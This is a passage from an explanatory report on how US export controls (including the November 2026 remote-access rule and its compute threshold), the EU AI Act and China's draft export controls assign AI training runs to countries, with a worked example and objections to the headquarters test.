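Chips could also help verify their own location. One approach would be to give each chip a secret digital key and have it sign a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,400 kilometers from Johor, couldn't answer a server in Johor in less than 44 milliseconds. Someone could delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but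 couldn't make it seem closer. The check would fail if someone extracted the key. It also wouldn't reveal which model the chip was training.

Outsiders therefore also need a link between the computation and the finished weights. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed "Proof-of-Training-Data", a class of protocols by which a developer could convince a verifier of what data produced a model. The protocols could also verify how much compute the training used. In one method, the developer commits to a random seed before training, so it can't choose a convenient one afterward. DePue had to recover seeds by searching trillions of combinations, whereas a cooperating developer could disclose them to the verifier. A verifier would still have to match even a complete proof to records of particular machines before assigning the run to a country.

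## Which nationality does the law look at?

Laws also have to connect AI models with countries, often without any record of where the training happened. The newest American chip controls depend on where a data center's customers have their head offices, because the American government wants to keep computing power from certain companies. The European Union's AI Act depends on where a company offers its model, because the EU wants to protect people in its own market. China's draft export controls depend on whether technology leaves China, because the Chinese government wants a say over where Chinese technology goes.

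### From the chip's destination to the customer's head office

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs American export controls, began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022. At first the controls depended mainly on a chip's destination. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a headquarters test. Since November 17, 2023, a seller has also needed a license to supply these chips to a company anywhere in the world if that company, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in China. The test also covers Macau and the other countries in "Country Group D:5", which are under an American arms embargo. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) counted 21 of these countries besides China.

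License decisions also depended on the combination of destination and headquarters. For shipments to some other groups of countries, BIS would normally presume that it should approve a license. If the buyer's ultimate parent was Chinese, it would presume that it should deny one, as the law firm Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* explains.

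Exporters were not always sure that the headquarters test was still in force. BIS had moved part of the test into another regulation in January 2025, then announced that it would not enforce that regulation's new requirements. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the test still applied.

However, it applied to buyers, not renters. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

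The Biden administration tried to limit such rentals in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Linklaters' *From Chips to AI Models* explains that, to qualify for certain authorizations, data-center operators would have had to stop customers headquartered outside a list of approved countries from using their capacity to train advanced models. The government never enforced the rule.

Congress then took up the Remote Access Security Act, which would legally treat remote access to a chip as an export. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Caijing reported that it was still before the Senate in August.

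That month, BIS's enforcement staff were reviewing how Chinese companies used Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they were listing countries where smugglers obtained chips for China and countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. Remote use was legal, so it was an unusual subject for an enforcement office. Stanciuc also thought it unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud contracts, because its powers concern the movement of goods.

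### The rule of November 2026

The new rule mostly avoids this difficulty by regulating the chips instead of the rental contracts. BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) for public inspection on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. In the accompanying press release, BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. BIS also says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS issued it.

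The main provision is an end-use control, which restricts supplying goods for a particular purpose. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a license if they know it will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. American law applies to the chip because of the technology in it, but the license requirement depends on where the data center's customer is headquartered.

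The control also applies to chips already abroad. Suppose a Norwegian data center bought its chips for European customers and later rents most of them to a Chinese developer. This change of use can require a license even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case.

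Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt. A data center could need a license to let ByteDance train a language model but not to let it run TikTok's recommendations on the same chips. To rely on the exemption, the operator would need to know what its customer was using the chips for, and cloud companies often don't know this.

Alongside the headquarters test, the rule extends the older destination test to five more countries. Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with a head office or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres*). An American cloud company could fill a data center in Johor,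 Malaysia, without this license, but it would still need a license under the end-use control before giving a Chinese developer more than the permitted amount of computing power.

### What makes an office the headquarters?

Under the rule, a subsidiary's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent has its head office. Spring, the Singaporean subsidiary through which ByteDance obtained access to chips in Norway, would count as Chinese because its ultimate parent has its head office in Beijing. Adding another company between Spring and ByteDance would not change this.

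It is less clear what makes an office the headquarters. BIS uses the phrase "headquartered in" without defining it, both in the summary that opens the rule and in the 2023 FAQ's answers about chip notifications and upgrades to chipmaking equipment. A company's registered office, its main place of business and the place where its senior managers make decisions can all be in different countries. American courts have faced this problem in deciding which state a company belongs to for federal lawsuits. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court chose the company's "nerve center", the place from which its officers direct its activities. The decision offers one workable definition, though it does not bind BIS in interpreting export controls.

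Place of incorporation would be a poor test of nationality for Chinese technology companies. It would miss Alibaba and ByteDance, whose managers run them from Hangzhou and Beijing, because their parent companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

Unlike the national datasets, American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster points out. A developer with its head office in Hong Kong therefore counts as Chinese under the remote-access rule.

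### How large a run fits under the threshold?

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that BIS uses to rate chips. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is working with. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The rating is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip handles them twice as fast and they are half as long. The threshold is therefore equivalent to:

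12,000,000 / (989 × 16) = about 758 H100s

For the more powerful B200, the threshold is about 300 chips. ByteDance's deal in Norway is over six times the threshold, and Tencent's deal with a Japanese provider is about fifty times the threshold.

Dividing 12 million by 16 gives a top speed of 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP on this much hardware would take:

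10^25 / (7.5 × 10^17 × 0.40) = 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 386 days

With 8-bit arithmetic and the same utilization, the run would take about 193 days. Few developers would want to spend that long training one model, so the threshold seriously hinders offshore runs of this size.

It hinders smaller runs much less. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 39 days and one of 10^23 FLOP in four. Nearly all the Chinese models in Epoch AI's chart are below 10^25 FLOP. If the rule works as intended, it could force the largest offshore runs to move or stop while leaving many others where they are. China's offshore share would then change more if runs are weighted by compute than if each run counts equally.

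Several Chinese customers might have to share one allowance, which would leave each of them less room under the threshold. The threshold also applies to linked data centers as a group. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources and work as a single unit. A developer could rent 700 H100s at each of five unconnected sites, but connecting the sites closely enough to train one model could make them count as a single data center. BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, and the firm considers the threshold and the method of adding up capacity key subjects for comment.

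### The European Union and the place of sale

The EU's AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, whether they are established in the EU or elsewhere (Article 2). Coverage depends on where a model is offered, not on any of the four rules for assigning a run to a country. This suits a product safety law, because a dangerous model can harm a user in Vienna just as much whether its developer is in Beijing or Paris.

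Under the Act's definitions, a company makes a model available when it supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. A company can therefore place a model on the market by publishing its weights.

Training a model in the EU is not enough to bring it under these duties. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If a Chinese company trained a model in a Finnish data center and offered it only in Asia, the run would be Finnish under the location rule, but the company would have no provider duties under the AI Act. Other Finnish law, such as energy and data protection rules, could still apply to the data center.

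The Act's threshold for systemic risk also applies regardless of where training takes place. Because the threshold is cumulative, a developer can't avoid it by splitting a run between countries. Annex XI requires providers to document technical information including training compute, training time and energy consumption. It does not mention the country where the machines were located, although "other relevant details" about training might include it.

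The drafters dealt most directly with training abroad in the copyright rules. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of authors and publishers to reserve their works from text and data mining. Recital 106 says the duty should apply regardless of where the copying for training took place. Otherwise, a provider could gain an advantage over competitors in Europe by training in a country with looser copyright rules. Recitals explain a law's purpose and do not create duties by themselves, so a court might still have to decide how far this one extends the Act's reach.

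A provider established outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. The location of the headquarters matters here only for enforcement, because the representative gives European regulators someone to contact when they cannot easily reach the head office.

### China's draft export controls

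On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that month that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but would not cover foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and open-source exports would have a simpler licensing procedure. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk reported that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

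Deployment differs from access in what leaves the country. A company that installs a model on servers in Frankfurt has sent the model's weights abroad, where someone could copy them, while one that answers German users' questions from servers in Hangzhou has sent only the answers. The older American position on cloud computing rested on a similar distinction, since a customer who rented a chip received computing power but not the chip.

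Neither report describes a ban on training abroad. Offshore training could still involve an export, because China's general regulations on technology trade cover transfers from China to other countries, including those made through investment or technical cooperation. A developer that trains in Malaysia may have to send its training code, cluster management software or an unfinished model there. If any of these is on the final list and not already public, the transfer could need a license, even between two parts of the same company.

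A Chinese developer could avoid the controls by training a model in Malaysia and serving customers from there, because the finished weights would never have been in China. If it brought the weights to China, fine-tuned them on Chinese data and sent them back, it would be exporting them. Officials probably didn't intend offshore training to be a way around the controls, so the final text may address it more clearly.

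### A Chinese developer that trains in Malaysia and sells in Europe

Suppose a company headquartered in Beijing rents 5,000 H100s from a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor in 2027. It trains a model there with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 116 days at 40 percent utilization. It then sells access to European businesses through an API.

Under the American rule, the rental requires a license because it is about 6.6 times the threshold. Whoever supplies the chips or changes their use, including the data center, must obtain the license, not simply the Chinese developer as the customer. If the chips are not yet in Malaysia, the seller also needs a license because of their destination. Renting through a Malaysian subsidiary would not avoid the license requirement, because the ultimate parent would still be in Beijing.

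Buying the chips could be harder than renting them. In January 2026, BIS began to consider exports of chips such as the H200 to China case by case, if the seller met certain conditions, but it kept a presumption of denial for companies outside China with a Chinese parent (Federal Register, 2026). On paper, the Beijing company would therefore have a better chance of buying H200s for use in China than in Malaysia. The exception may be limited to China because its conditions were designed for shipments there, but the difference is hard to explain by where the chips would be most useful to a Chinese developer.

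In the EU, the company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk when it places the model on the market. It must notify the European Commission, appoint a representative, document the model and assess its risks. Its duties would be the same if it had trained the model in Texas. Under China's draft, the controls would not cover European customers' access through the API, but the company might need permission to send restricted technology to Johor.

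Changing one fact at a time shows what each law depends on:

| Change to the case | American remote-access rule | EU AI Act | China's draft controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains in Norway instead | Still needs a license for the rental, but the extra license for Malaysia no longer applies | No change | Probably no change |
| It rents 700 H100s instead of 5,000 | Below the threshold, though the run now takes over two years | No change | Probably no change |
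| It does not offer the model in the EU | No change | No duties as a provider | No change for the transfer to Malaysia |
| It installs the model on servers in Germany | No change for the training | No change | May need a license if the model is restricted and the weights leave China |
| Its head office moves to Singapore and it has no Chinese parent | The rental may no longer need a license | No change | Still covers restricted technology leaving China |

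The national datasets would give different results again. Epoch AI's chart would attribute the model to China in the first four variations and to Singapore in the last, even if the same people did the work in the same offices.

### Objections to the headquarters test

The last row of the table also raises the most obvious objection to the test, which is that a company can move its headquarters on paper more cheaply than it can move its researchers. *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu, 2026) reports that Chinese technology and semiconductor companies are increasingly setting up corporate entities in Singapore and factories in Malaysia to weaken their association with China. Manus, an AI company founded in China, went further and moved its head office to Singapore in 2025.

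The ultimate-parent test handles the first kind of move well, since a new subsidiary leaves the parent where it was. It works less well for a company like Manus. BIS tells suppliers to check for direct and indirect ownership or control by people in China, but having a Chinese shareholder doesn't make a company headquartered in China. A "nerve center" definition of headquarters would help by disregarding an office in Singapore if the managers still worked in Beijing. If the managers really had moved, the government would have to decide whether it was worried about their location, their citizenship or their ties to the Chinese state. The headquarters test addresses only their location.

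Suppliers may also be unable to find out who their customers are. According to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, guidance that BIS issued in May 2025 lists it as a warning sign when a supplier can't determine where a customer or its parent is headquartered. American export law also treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a data center can't protect itself by asking no questions. These rules are a reasonable way to deal with careless suppliers, but they are less effective against forged documents and hidden owners, especially when the data center and the customer both profit from the deal.

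Another objection is that the rule gives the United States power over transactions that involve no Americans. A Malaysian company that rents its data center in Malaysia to a Chinese customer, under a contract that is legal in both countries, could still need permission from Washington. BIS says it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. A government that has encouraged data centers as a source of investment could see this as interference in its economy.

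The usual reply is that the chips contain American technology and have long been subject to American conditions after export, and that a buyer who dislikes those conditions can buy other chips. This argument is fairly strong for future purchases but weaker for a data center that bought its chips when renting them to Chinese customers was legal. The 90-day period and the possibility of a license reduce the unfairness but don't remove it. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may have grounds for a challenge.

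The EU's law also applies to foreign developers, but they can avoid it by staying out of the European market. A Chinese developer can't avoid the American test that way, because the test depends on the company's nationality, not on where it does business.

The location of a company's headquarters is also a crude measure of danger. A Beijing company that trains a weather forecasting model could need the same license as one that works with the Chinese military, while a Singapore-based company could work with that military and pass the test. BIS can consider these differences when it reviews applications, and other controls cover military uses and blacklisted companies. A narrower test based on use would be fairer in principle, but a model's later uses are hard to predict during training, and a data center can more easily check where a customer is headquartered than what it intends to do with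 the model.
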